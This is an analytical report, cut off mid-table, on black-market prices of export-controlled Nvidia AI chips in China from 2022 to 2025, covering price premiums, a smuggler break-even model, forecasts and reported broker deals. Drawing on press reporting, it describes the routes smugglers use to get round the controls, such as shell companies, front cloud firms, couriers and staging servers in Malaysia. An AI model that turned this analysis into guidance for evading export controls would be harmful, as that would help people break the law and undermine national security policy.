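# Black-market prices of export-controlled AI chips and what they show about smuggling

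## What a black-market premium can and cannot show

AI chips are processors that do very many calculations in parallel, which is the kind of work that training and running a large AI model consists of. Nvidia, an American company, designs the ones that buyers in China most want. They seldom change hands singly. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell mount eight of them in one machine, along with ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking, and this eight-GPU server is the usual unit of sale. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the trade's name for the chip.)

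Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China. The chips still reach China through a black market, meaning the trade in chips that left the legal supply chain in breach of US export controls. Some sources call this the grey market. Reporters and courts have recorded some of the prices, but they are easy to misinterpret. A high price is consistent both with effective controls that let few chips through and with smuggling so profitable that the chips keep coming.

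### The rules and the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered chips that passed both a threshold for computing performance and a threshold for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second threshold as 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions. The rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also covers computers that contain such chips. Sellers need a licence for exports to China, re-exports from third countries and transfers within China, and BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial.

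The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, met both thresholds, and so did its 2022 successor, the H100. Nvidia then made versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower data exchange. Demand on the black market depends heavily on what buyers can get legally. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) judged the A800 and H800 not much worse than the originals, and guessed that there would be almost no smuggling of the banned chips if enough of these versions were on sale.

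A second rule, in October 2023, closed that gap. It dropped the data-exchange test, as National Law Review explains, and restricted any chip that exceeds either the performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is roughly performance per unit of chip area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to catch chips that sat below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, according to Export Compliance Daily. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), in force from 17 November 2023, also extended the licence requirement from China to three lists of destinations of concern, with exceptions for close US partners. Most companies elsewhere could still buy the same chips without a licence, and the Chinese price is measured against what they pay.

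The price record also includes the H20, H200, B200 and B300, which the table below lists after the earlier chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggled volumes by the research group Epoch AI, gives the history of the H20. The best account of the H200 and B300 is an April 2026 Reuters story, which The Standard published as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

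| Chip | What it is | Standing for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020 | Licence needed since October 2022; many entered legally before that |
| H100 | Successor to the A100, 2022 | Never legally on sale in China |
| A800, H800 | Versions of the two above with slower data exchange | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | Weaker chip, designed to comply with the controls then in force | Licence needed from April 2025; Washington relented in July 2025, and China then restricted imports |
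| H200 | H100 with more memory | Approved by both governments but not shipping as of April 2026 |
| B200 | Chip of the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's | Barred |
| B300 | Stronger Blackwell chip, shipping since September 2025 | Barred |

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, a summary of Financial Times reporting from July 2025, adds that anyone who has paid the proper taxes may trade them. The same sale can therefore be lawful in Shenzhen and still breach the US rule, because the United States claims authority over transfers inside China as well. In practice, people who buy the chips abroad and move them face far more legal risk than the stallholder who finally sells them. One Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that his chips came from Hong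 Kong and that he did not know where they had been before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

Because of this split in the law, sellers advertise the chips, which gives researchers public prices to study. Few contraband goods have them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

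### The price ratio and its three parts

The price ratio is the price of a server in China divided by the price of the same server where its sale is legal. The premium is the ratio minus one, expressed as a percentage. In April 2026, Reuters' sources said an eight-GPU B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and about $550,000 in the United States. The ratio was therefore about 1.8 and the premium about 80%.

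Press reports often confuse price ratios with premiums. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a repost that relays figures from the South China Morning Post, gives a premium "between 2.5x and 4x". Those figures are ratios, equivalent to a premium of 150% to 300%. The "5x to 6x markup" in the Tom's Hardware headline is also a ratio, equivalent to a premium of 400% to 500%.

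The ratio has a clear advantage over the raw Chinese price because it removes worldwide price changes. The US price of a B300 server rose from around $500,000 to about $550,000 between late 2025 and April 2026, according to The Standard, so some of the increase in China over those months would probably have happened even without smuggling or policing.

Three things can make up a premium:

- handling and brokers' costs, meaning the price of buying through intermediaries, moving the goods and finding a customer
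- risk compensation, which pays smugglers for expected seizures and punishment
- scarcity rent, the part of the price above all costs, which sellers earn because supply is restricted

Handling looks like the smallest of these for an expensive chip. Grunewald and Aird estimated the extra cost of two ways of organising the trade. Buying small lots through many shell companies would add about $4,700 a chip, or 14% of the $35,000 that an H100 then cost. Buying in bulk through a small cloud company run as a front would add about $580, or 1.6%. Nearly all of the extra cost is salaries, offices and data-centre space; freight is less than a dollar a chip. The estimates are rough. The 95% interval around the $4,700 runs from $93 to $410,000, and the inputs rest mostly on what the pair call their intuitions. The estimates also date from 2023 and leave out whatever margin brokers inside China take.

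The handling cost per chip does not depend much on the chip's price, which matters when comparing premiums over time. The same $4,700 is 47% of the price of a $10,000 A100. A high percentage premium on a cheap card may therefore mostly cover handling, while the same percentage premium on a B300 server almost certainly does not.

Grunewald and Aird deliberately left out scarcity rent. Their figures are the least that smugglers could charge and still break even, and they say that supply and demand in China might let smugglers charge far more. The rent goes to whoever controls the bottleneck, perhaps a company that can place large orders without drawing scrutiny or a broker whom buyers trust. CNAS estimated the likely profits from three smuggling cases at about $140 million, compared with a BIS export enforcement budget of $55 million a year. The estimate relies on press reports, but it suggests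 that the rent was substantial well before prices rose in 2026.

The gap between two prices includes the smuggler's costs as well as any profit. Freedom Bunker computes a spread of $225,000 to $280,000 on each B300 chip in December 2026, but concedes that this is "before bribes, freight and prison time". The price does not show how much those items reduce the spread.

### When a shipment pays

A smuggler's decision fits in one line. Let W be the price of a server outside China, P its price inside, and k the handling cost. Let q be the probability of losing the shipment, and F the penalty that comes with the loss, including the money value that the smuggler puts on time in prison. On average the trade pays if

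(1 − q)P − W − k − qF > 0

The first term is the expected revenue, given that only a share 1 − q of shipments arrives. The smuggler spends W and k whether or not the shipment arrives. The last term is the expected punishment.

If k and F are zero and the premium is 50%, about what Tom's Hardware reported for B200 servers in July 2025, a smuggler breaks even when one shipment in three fails to arrive. For example, if a server costs $300,000 outside and sells for $450,000 inside, a smuggler who sends three and loses one spends $900,000 and takes in $900,000 from the other two. In general, with no other costs, the break-even loss rate is 1 − W/P.

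Adding the other costs back lowers the loss rate a smuggler can bear. Solving the inequality for q gives a maximum of (P − W − k)/(P + F), and the table shows this maximum for four price ratios.

| Price ratio | No other costs | Handling at 14% of W | Penalty equal to W | Penalty of five times W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 24% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 62% | 50% | 25% |
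| 5 | 80% | 77% | 67% | 40% |

*Highest share of shipments that a smuggler can lose without losing money. The last two columns set handling costs at zero.*

These figures are upper limits. If the trade continues at a ratio of 1.5, smugglers presumably expect to lose fewer than one shipment in three, but they might expect to lose one in five or one in a hundred. Grunewald and Aird assumed that about 2% of chips would go missing on the way. With that loss rate, handling at 14% and no penalty, a premium of 16% covers the smuggler's costs. The other 34 points of a 50% premium must then be either scarcity rent or compensation for the risk of punishment. The price doesn't show how much is due to each, so it can't establish how dangerous the trade is. For punishment to account for all 34 points, the smuggler in the example would have to value the penalty at nearly $5 million for every lost server,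 which isn't absurd for someone who faces years in an American prison.

The formula also applies the penalty only when the goods are lost, but investigators often learn of a shipment long after the buyer has paid for it. Epoch AI argues that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier deals. A smuggler may therefore be prosecuted even after delivering every server. This can be corrected by replacing qF with dF, where d is the chance of being punished for a shipment whether or not it arrived. A crackdown can then raise the premium without any seizures if it makes smugglers think d has risen.

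Smugglers also face different values of k, q and F. Someone with a good route and a cooperative supplier can make money at a price where a beginner would lose it. The market price has to cover the costs of the highest-cost smuggler who still finds buyers, and smugglers with lower costs keep the difference as profit.

### Price and volume together

Because smugglers differ, more of them find it worthwhile to bring chips in as the price rises, which gives the black market an ordinary supply curve. Chinese buyers make up the demand side and buy fewer chips as the price rises. The price is set where the two curves cross, so it can go up because demand has risen or because supply has shrunk, and telling these cases apart requires knowing the volume of chips sold.

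| Price in China | Volume smuggled in | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | A supply cut, from enforcement or from fewer chips to divert |
| Up | Up | Stronger demand |
| Down | Up | Easier smuggling |
| Down | Down | Weaker demand, for instance because a legal alternative appears |

Reuters' sources in the April 2026 report attributed the near-doubling of B300 prices both to a crackdown that sharply reduced supply and to strong demand for computing from Chinese technology companies. Both explanations may well be true. Each would raise the price, but the crackdown would reduce the number of servers entering China while strong demand would increase it, so the number that entered that spring could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. Even a good count would show only which effect was stronger.

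US policy can also raise black-market prices by increasing demand, even without enforcement. According to Tom's Hardware, demand for smuggled B200s rose sharply when Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and the market became quieter once Nvidia said that H20 licences were coming. Buyers had lost a legal substitute and then expected to get it back. The report describes no change in how hard the chips were to smuggle. Someone who looked only at the B200 price could have mistaken the effect of the halt in H20 sales for a successful crackdown on smuggling.

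Expectations also make the timing harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, citing the New York Post, reports that a trader predicted in November 2026 that the current supply would run out within two or three months. Traders who believe this will hold on to their stock and ask for more, so the price rises before arrivals fall, or even if they never do. A trader with stock to sell also has a reason to spread the prediction.

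A supply cut can push the price up only so far. *WP*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of the Washington Post's reporting, cites a Shenzhen trader who says that curbs by the US government or Nvidia raise the price, but that beyond some point demand becomes very low, which is bad for his business. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. It also determines whether smugglers as a group take in more or less money after a crackdown.

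The test is hard to apply because few people can observe how many chips are smuggled. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether volume rose or fell from one quarter to the next, which is about how long price jumps have taken.

### Faults in the recorded prices

The price side of the test is better documented, but it is weaker than the precise-looking figures suggest. Most of the figures are prices that traders quoted to reporters, with no evidence that a server sold for that amount. Freedom Bunker reports a price of 22 million yuan for a B300 server from three resellers, but it also reports a Shenzhen reseller saying that such servers had "long been out of stock" in his channels. A quote for a server that the seller cannot deliver is weak evidence of the market price. Buyers also drop out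 as quotes rise. According to The Standard, by April 2026 some companies could no longer afford to buy and were looking at renting.

Some offers may be fraudulent. The New York Post could not verify the listings it found at $3 million and more, and people who know the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, Hindustan Times reports. Traders in Shenzhen show the goods only after the buyer has paid in advance, according to The Insider, so a visitor who does not pay has little way to check them. Several brokers can also advertise the same machine, so counting listings can overstate supply. CNAS found online listings that, taken at face value, implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but its researchers called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

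The comparison price is as much of a problem as the Chinese one. B300 servers vary because each maker adds its own processors, memory and networking. During 2026 the press reported US prices from $400,000 to $1.2 million, so the choice of US price alone can triple the ratio of the Chinese price to the US price. For older chips, the Chinese price may not isolate smuggling. Some A100 machines on sale in China entered legally before October 2022, and a price that mixes those with smuggled ones only partly reflects smuggling.

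Converting yuan prices to dollars can distort comparisons. Thubron's TechSpot article *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* converts 4 million yuan to $589,000 and 8 million yuan to $1.1 million, so a price that doubled in yuan rose by 87% in dollars. Freedom Bunker converts 22 million yuan to $3 million, while The Insider converts 20 million yuan to about $3 million, which hides a 10% difference. Yuan figures are safer where a source gives them. Chinese sellers also owe tax on these deals, and the prices quoted in the press do not list it separately.

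The lack of manufacturer support, by contrast, means the ratio understates what Chinese buyers are paying for access to the hardware. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so the buyer gets a machine with no warranty, and any repairs have to be done without Nvidia's help. A legal server on the same terms would sell for less than the US list price. Nobody has estimated the size of this discount.

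Because the errors do not cancel in any known way, changes in price are more reliable than price levels, as long as the same people are quoting for the same machine in the same currency. Reuters' sources quoted about 4 million yuan for a B300 server in late 2025 and about 7 million in April 2026. The traders may have exaggerated both times, but they would have had to exaggerate much more in April for exaggeration alone to explain the rise.

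## 2022 to 2024: from a few A100s at double the price to an organised trade in H100s

The earliest detailed prices come from Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). That June, reporters went to Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen. Shops in the district's SEG Plaza skyscraper didn't advertise banned AI chips, but vendors would discuss them with a buyer who asked quietly. Two vendors offered small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price. In Hong Kong, vendors quoted HK$150,000 ($19,150) per card to a start-up co-founder who wanted two to four A100s, with no warranty or support.

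These quotes come from different sellers in two cities but are within 5% of each other, so there was probably a going rate. However, they are only asking prices. The article mentions one completed purchase, of four A100s by the economics department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, but does not give the price.

Ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China told Reuters that they could easily get small numbers of A100s. Only one could get H100s, which had been on the market since March. Typical customers were app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers. Large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba were buying the A800 and H800, which they could still order legally in huge quantities. The vendors mainly bought surplus stock that reached the market after Nvidia had shipped large orders to big American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan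 and Singapore. Neither source yielded many chips at a time. Reuters could not estimate the total, but cited an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a model like OpenAI's GPT would require more than 30,000 A100s.

Enforcement can't have raised these prices much. Grunewald and Aird wrote in October 2023 that, to their knowledge, no US enforcement activity specifically targeted AI chip smuggling. BIS had nine export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Vendors were still careful enough to speak only anonymously, so part of the $10,000 premium on an A100 may have paid them for risk. But handling, estimated at $4,700 a chip, could account for nearly half of the premium, and the chips were also scarce. Grunewald and Aird note that some Chinese orders for Nvidia chips would take over half a year to arrive,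 and that demand exceeded supply outside China too. Because a 100% premium arose with almost no enforcement, later premiums should be attributed to enforcement only with caution.

Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, told Reuters that the premium could collapse once many of the AI start-ups behind the buying left the market.

### The forecasts of October 2023

Two papers from October 2023 tried to estimate how large the trade could become. Erich Grunewald worked on both, so any agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

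Neither paper found much smuggling yet. Grunewald and Aird expected hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) also gave a rough guess of hundreds, plausibly low thousands, and attributed more of the smuggling to independent entrepreneurs than to state-backed networks.

The forecasts for later years estimated how many chips smugglers could get if they tried to smuggle on a large scale and enforcement stayed roughly the same. CNAS forecast thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, with simulations ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In 2025, CNAS reported that its 2023 median forecast for 2024 had been 12,500 chips. Grunewald and Aird's median for 2025 was 5,500, with an interval from 150 to 200,000. They had modelled the two ways of organising the trade separately, estimating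 1,500 chips a year for many small shell companies and 14,000 for a few cloud companies run as fronts, and chose a figure between the two.

Grunewald and Aird also proposed that smuggling more than 25,000 chips a year, counting only Nvidia's two latest generations, would "partly void" the US restrictions. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It is about the number of A100s that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, and they thought a supply of this size should sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for the next five years or so. They estimated a probability of about 20% that smuggling would exceed the threshold in 2025, and perhaps a 70% chance that BIS would suspect it within a year if it did.

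CNAS set a much stricter goal of limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single lab needs. By that standard, the controls were already close to failing in 2023.

The papers predicted that smuggling would grow because the performance thresholds were fixed while Nvidia's chips kept improving. Each new generation would widen the gap between what Chinese buyers could get legally and what everyone else could. Global chip production was also rising, and CNAS reasoned that more chips would mean more opportunities for diversion.

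### What reporters saw in 2024

The legal supply shrank faster than these slow trends alone would explain. In October 2023 Washington barred exports of the A800 and H800 to China, and Nvidia lost orders worth at least $5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024). Grunewald and Aird estimated from press reports that four Chinese companies had ordered about 500,000 A800s for delivery in 2023 and 2024, though they thought the number might be as low as 200,000. Replacing only a small part of these orders would have taken smuggling above every central forecast.

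Gregory Allen, who directs an AI research centre at the think tank CSIS, submitted written testimony titled *DeepSeek* to the House science committee in 2025. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources told him large H100 operations were under way by early 2024.

The first evidence from 2024 still showed only small purchases. That January, Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found that companies, universities and government bodies had obtained small quantities of A100s, A800s, H800s and H100s, according to Notebookcheck. Tenders are good evidence because buyers write them for their own purposes rather than for journalists. But they can miss large purchases, since a private company that wants thousands of banned chips does not need to publish a tender.

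Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many said they had dozens of high-end chips available each month, and most took preorders for delivery within weeks. Unlike the Hong Kong vendors a year earlier, some sellers offered a three-year guarantee with repairs and replacements, though without Nvidia's involvement.

The Wall Street Journal checked some of this by confirming purchases with Chinese buyers and examining transaction records, customs filings and photographs. Two filings from March 2024 show a Shenzhen merchant receiving 20 Nvidia chips from Singapore and 40 from Taiwan. The merchant said they were A100s, but the filings don't name the model. The Journal could not learn the size of the whole market, and acknowledged that sellers might be advertising chips they didn't have or passing off refurbished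 ones as new.

They also interviewed a student who had been paid $100 a chip to carry six chips from Singapore to China in his luggage in autumn 2023. At the Journal's prices, an A100 sold in China for $12,500 more than elsewhere, so the courier earned less than 1% of the difference. The Singapore broker who arranged the job said he avoided big orders because they would be too conspicuous.

Other people in the trade took big orders. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, an August 2024 New York Times report by Swanson and Fu, describes a vendor in Shenzhen whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner there said he had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to mainland China. He showed the reporters photographs and a message to his supplier arranging the April delivery for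 $103 million. This evidence makes his claim more credible, but he chose and supplied it himself. The newspaper said the scale of the trade was unclear, but that the sales its reporters heard about were far larger than any previously reported in China.

The same investigation found firmer evidence of who was buying. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that worked on it with the newspaper, identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began. Procurement records that The Wall Street Journal reviewed list Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the main buyers, though the quantities were limited.

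The third investigation, The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, goes into the most detail on large deals. It reports that an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia, who called himself William, had the company set up a shell company there. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to a passage quoted by Epoch AI. CNAS recounts that the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre, where the servers stayed for some weeks before going on to China. Few of the stallholders in Huaqiangbei could have managed this kind of deal, which needs capital, a plausible company and somebody who can handle an inspection.

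Summaries differ on how much more The Information uncovered. Allen says its journalists interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks, and that each provided evidence of H100 transactions worth more than $100 million. If so, the eight together sold more than $800 million worth, or about 16,000 H100s at William's price of $50,000 a chip. CNAS describes interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorised distributors, plus a review of procurement documents, but makes the weaker claim that the outlet tracked "multiple instances" of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's list of known cases has only four H100 cases of this size besides the one in the New York Times, and only two of those four cover a resale in China. The number of networks is probably right, but the $800 million depends on Allen's wording alone.

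The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is another disputed buyer. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, claimed that DeepSeek and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s, but this remains unproven. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s. Allen points out that the company would have every reason to hide H100s, but also that much of its engineering makes sense for the H800's slower data exchange.

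### How the forecasts held up

The Wall Street Journal put its findings in context by comparing smuggling with Nvidia's sales. It cited a CNAS estimate that smugglers moved a median of 12,500 chips a year, which would be about half a percent of the more than 2.6 million A100s, H100s and scaled-down versions sold worldwide in 2023. But the 12,500 figure was the conditional forecast from October 2023 and was not derived from actual shipments.

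Three broker deals (the sale in the New York Times, William's order and one more on Epoch AI's list) add up to 9,200 chips, almost three quarters of the median forecast for all of 2024. Journalists are unlikely to have found most of the trade. CNAS later estimated the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, more than ten times the earlier median forecast and well above the 25,000 that Grunewald and Aird had treated as enough to partly void the controls.

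The central forecasts were evidently too low. The true figure evidently fell within the intervals, but an interval from hundreds to hundreds of thousands would contain almost any plausible figure.

### What the brokers made

For two deals, Epoch AI lists both what the chips cost at the manufacturer's price and what they sold for.

| Deal | Chips | Purchase value | Resale value | Difference | Gross margin (share of resale value) | Markup on purchase value |
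|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen business owner | about 2,000 | about $50m | $103m | $53m | 51% | 106% |
| Broker who called himself Mike | 4,800 | $180m | $230m | $50m | 22% | 28% |

One smuggler's margin appears to be more than twice the other's, but most of the difference probably comes from how the purchase values were calculated.

The $103 million comes from the message that Swanson and Fu saw, but the $50 million looks like an estimate added afterwards. It works out at $25,000 a chip, the usual price of a single H100 according to The Wall Street Journal. But the Shenzhen owner was shipping whole servers, which cost more than eight bare chips. Legal buyers paid about $280,000 to $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, according to TweakTown's *China's black market price of NVIDIA's H100 AI GPU has plummeted*, so 250 servers would have cost $70 million to $75 million. That lowers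 the markup to between 37% and 47%, and the gross margin to about 30%.

It is also unclear who earned this margin. The price in a message to a supplier would normally be what the owner was paying. If so, his own customer paid more than $103 million, and the difference in the table went to people further up the supply chain.

The second deal's purchase value works out to $37,500 a chip, or $300,000 a server. The deal is easier to interpret because its prices are for whole machines, but its source is harder to trace. Epoch AI lists Mike directly after William, which suggests that the original source is The Information. CNAS took its three large cases from the New York Times and The Information, which is consistent with this. Without the original account, it is impossible to tell whether the $180 million came from an invoice, a broker's recollection or another calculation from list prices.

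Even the smaller markup was worth $50 million. The broker would have had to pay for freight, data-centre space, shell companies and other middlemen out of that. No source reports how much profit remained.

### Falling H100 prices

The deals also give a price per server, so they can be compared with quotes from the open market. The ratios below use the legal price of $280,000 to $300,000.

| Evidence from 2024 | Price of a server with eight H100s | Price ratio |
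|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen business owner, $103m for about 2,000 chips | about $412,000 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| William's order, $120m for 300 servers | $400,000 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Mike's deal, $230m for 4,800 chips | $383,000 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Market quotes at their peak, 3m yuan | $420,000 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Market quotes after the fall, 2.7m to 2.8m yuan | $378,000 to $392,000 | 1.3 to 1.4 |

Brokers' accounts of H100 server prices agree more closely than one might expect. Chinese buyers paid about 30% to 50% more than legal buyers, whether they ordered one server or several hundred. Epoch AI says that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which looks too high for H100 servers in 2024. CNAS says that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones. That is fair compared with the doubled A100 price of 2023, but buyers still paid around $100,000 extra for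 each server.

The market quotes in the table come from a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN, relayed by TweakTown. Prices fell in 2024, by October at the latest. UDN reported a drop of more than 10%, which slightly overstates it. A fall from 3 million yuan to between 2.7 and 2.8 million is 7% to 10%. The drop exceeds 10% only if the mainland peak is compared with the Hong Kong price of 2.6 million yuan.

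Traders were selling because Nvidia's next chip, the H200, was about to arrive. Some had hoarded large numbers of H100s and wanted to sell them before they lost value. Prices could therefore fall without H100s becoming any easier to smuggle. The H200 also exceeded the US limits, so its arrival would lower H100 prices in China mainly if smugglers brought it in too. The traders may have expected that, or they may have expected H100 prices to fall worldwide.

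UDN's figures can also be used to estimate how many lost servers traders could absorb. According to TweakTown, traders could easily make a profit of 10% to 20% after shipping, tariffs and other charges when the price was at its peak. If this is a percentage of everything they spent and excludes lost shipments, a trader would break even after losing between 9% and 17% of the servers, even if nobody went to prison. Without those charges, a trader could lose about 30% at the peak price ratio and still break even. Traders who kept going in 2024 presumably expected to lose fewer than one server in six.

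The Wall Street Journal reports a much larger fall. In July 2024, the distributors it cites typically asked $22,500 for an A100 and $32,400 for an H100, and said prices had more than halved since the previous summer. They attributed the fall to steadier supply and less panic buying.

The halving doesn't fit the A100 prices. If $22,500 was less than half the earlier price, A100s must have cost over $45,000 in the summer of 2023, but vendors were quoting $20,000 that June. Prices could have spiked in a brief panic later that summer, which would explain why the sellers remembered it. They may also have been thinking mainly of the H100, which only one vendor in ten could get in 2023. Based on the recorded quotes, the A100 was 12.5% more expensive in July 2024 than in June 2023.

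The premium on the H100 is uncertain too. It is 30% if the legal price of a single chip was $25,000, as the Journal reported. Grunewald and Aird used $35,000 in late 2023, which would put a smuggled H100 at $32,400 below the legal price. The server prices are a better guide, since the sources agree more closely on what a legal server cost.

The H100 trade clearly grew between mid-2023 and late 2024, while its prices seem to have fallen. This suggests that supply grew faster than demand, even though demand was also growing after the ban on the A800 and H800. Delivery times support this. In 2023, Chinese buyers waited over half a year for some of the chips they could legally order, whereas in 2024 distributors promised smuggled chips in one or two weeks.

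Smugglers had probably become better at their work, but they also had more chips to divert. The Wall Street Journal notes that server makers often order more than they need in case demand jumps, and some of that surplus could reach brokers. If the worldwide shortage had lasted, the same smugglers using the same routes might have had far fewer chips to sell.

### Why A100s were cheap to rent

In 2024 the Financial Times found that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. That is about $0.75 per chip instead of $1.25. It was unclear how the chips had reached China, but tech companies and resellers said that sellers advertised them openly on Chinese social media and shopping sites. In 2026, when prices in China were no longer lower, Tom's Hardware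 attributed the earlier discount to an abundant supply of smuggled chips.

The rental price alone is not enough to support that explanation. Once a server is running, its owner has already spent the purchase price and will rent it out for anything above the cost of electricity, staff and space. The rent therefore depends on how many servers are already in data centres and how many people want to use them, so it can be low even if bringing in another server has become very hard.

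It is doubtful that the owners had both paid smugglers' prices and were earning a normal return. At $6 an hour, a server in constant use earns $52,560 a year. Eight A100s at the distributors' asking price of $22,500 each cost $180,000, so the chips alone would take almost three and a half years to pay for themselves, before running costs, or nearly seven if customers used the server half the time. At the usual price of $10,000 a chip, constant use would recover the money in about a year and a half.

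Many owners had probably paid the lower pre-ban price, since CNAS notes that Chinese buyers could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 ban. Others may have paid high prices in 2023, expecting more customers than they got. In both cases the cheap rentals came from past purchases and disappointing demand. Capacity may well have stood idle, but that is also an inference, because nobody has published figures on how heavily these servers were used.

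Smuggling could still have lowered A100 rental prices indirectly. The A100 was four years old by 2024, and customers who could rent a smuggled H100 had less reason to rent an A100. But if A100s had become easy to smuggle, their purchase price should have fallen towards $10,000, and in July 2024 it was still more than double that. The H100 is a better test because China had no old legal stock of it to push the price down. Distributors could deliver H100s within weeks at 30% to 50% above the legal price, which is much stronger evidence of easy smuggling than low A100 rental prices.

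## 2025: the H20 ban, a billion dollars of smuggled servers and the first prosecutions

At the start of 2025, the H20 was the one Nvidia AI chip that Chinese companies could still buy legally and in quantity. It stayed under the October 2023 limits because it does far fewer calculations per second than an H100. It has plenty of fast memory, though, which makes it better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China, and sales stopped.

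Chinese buyers had lost a legal substitute, as they had with the A800 and H800 in 2023. The H20 ban probably also changed which chips they wanted. While the H20 was legal, buyers could choose between a weaker chip with a warranty and a stronger smuggled chip without one. After April, neither could be bought legally, so black-market buyers had little reason to ask for the weaker chip. The obvious choice was the B200, which had recently gone on sale elsewhere.

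### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The contracts are better evidence than the asking prices reporters had collected in Shenzhen two years earlier, because they record prices that two parties agreed on, but they don't prove that the goods arrived. The newspaper attributed nearly $400 million of the sales to one distributor, so a mistake about that company could change the total a lot.

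An eight-GPU B200 server cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, or roughly $415,000 to $485,000 at the time. The whole billion dollars would have bought between 2,050 and 2,400 of these servers, containing about 16,000 to 19,000 chips. CNAS's central estimate for 2024 averages 35,000 chips a quarter, so the newspaper's figure doesn't show that the trade had grown. It covers the deals reporters could trace, and they probably missed some very large ones. US prosecutors have since alleged that a single scheme diverted about $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

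The Financial Times put the markup at about 50% over the American price, which implies an American price of about $280,000 to $325,000. That seems low, since legal buyers had paid almost as much in 2024 for an H100 server, an older and much slower machine. If legal buyers paid $350,000 for the newer one, the premium was 19% to 39%.

Either way, the premium was close to the 30% to 50% charged on H100 servers in 2024. Demand had jumped, but sellers could not charge a much higher markup than a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that smugglers could bring in more servers fairly easily, so the extra demand mostly increased sales rather than prices. Confirming this would require a Chinese B200 price from before the ban, but published prices start only after it.

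The H20 ban and its reversal are the closest thing in the price record to an experiment. Demand for smuggled B200s rose when the H20 was banned and cooled in July, when Nvidia expected to sell the H20 again. But B200s were only becoming widely available that spring, so some of the rise would have happened even with the H20 on sale. The evidence for the July slowdown also comes from distributors' accounts rather than sales figures. The slowdown was probably brief, because China then restricted H20 imports itself.

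### Whose law the trade breaks

Most of the servers reach China through Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department requires a licence to ship them to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the later Earthmade case, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). An order from either country therefore looks ordinary, and the supplier has to decide whether to believe what the customer says the machines are for.

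| Step | Who takes it | Whose law it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the servers | A pass-through company that claims to be the end user or to have one | Local fraud law, if the buyer lies to the supplier; US law, if the buyer is already arranging an export to China |
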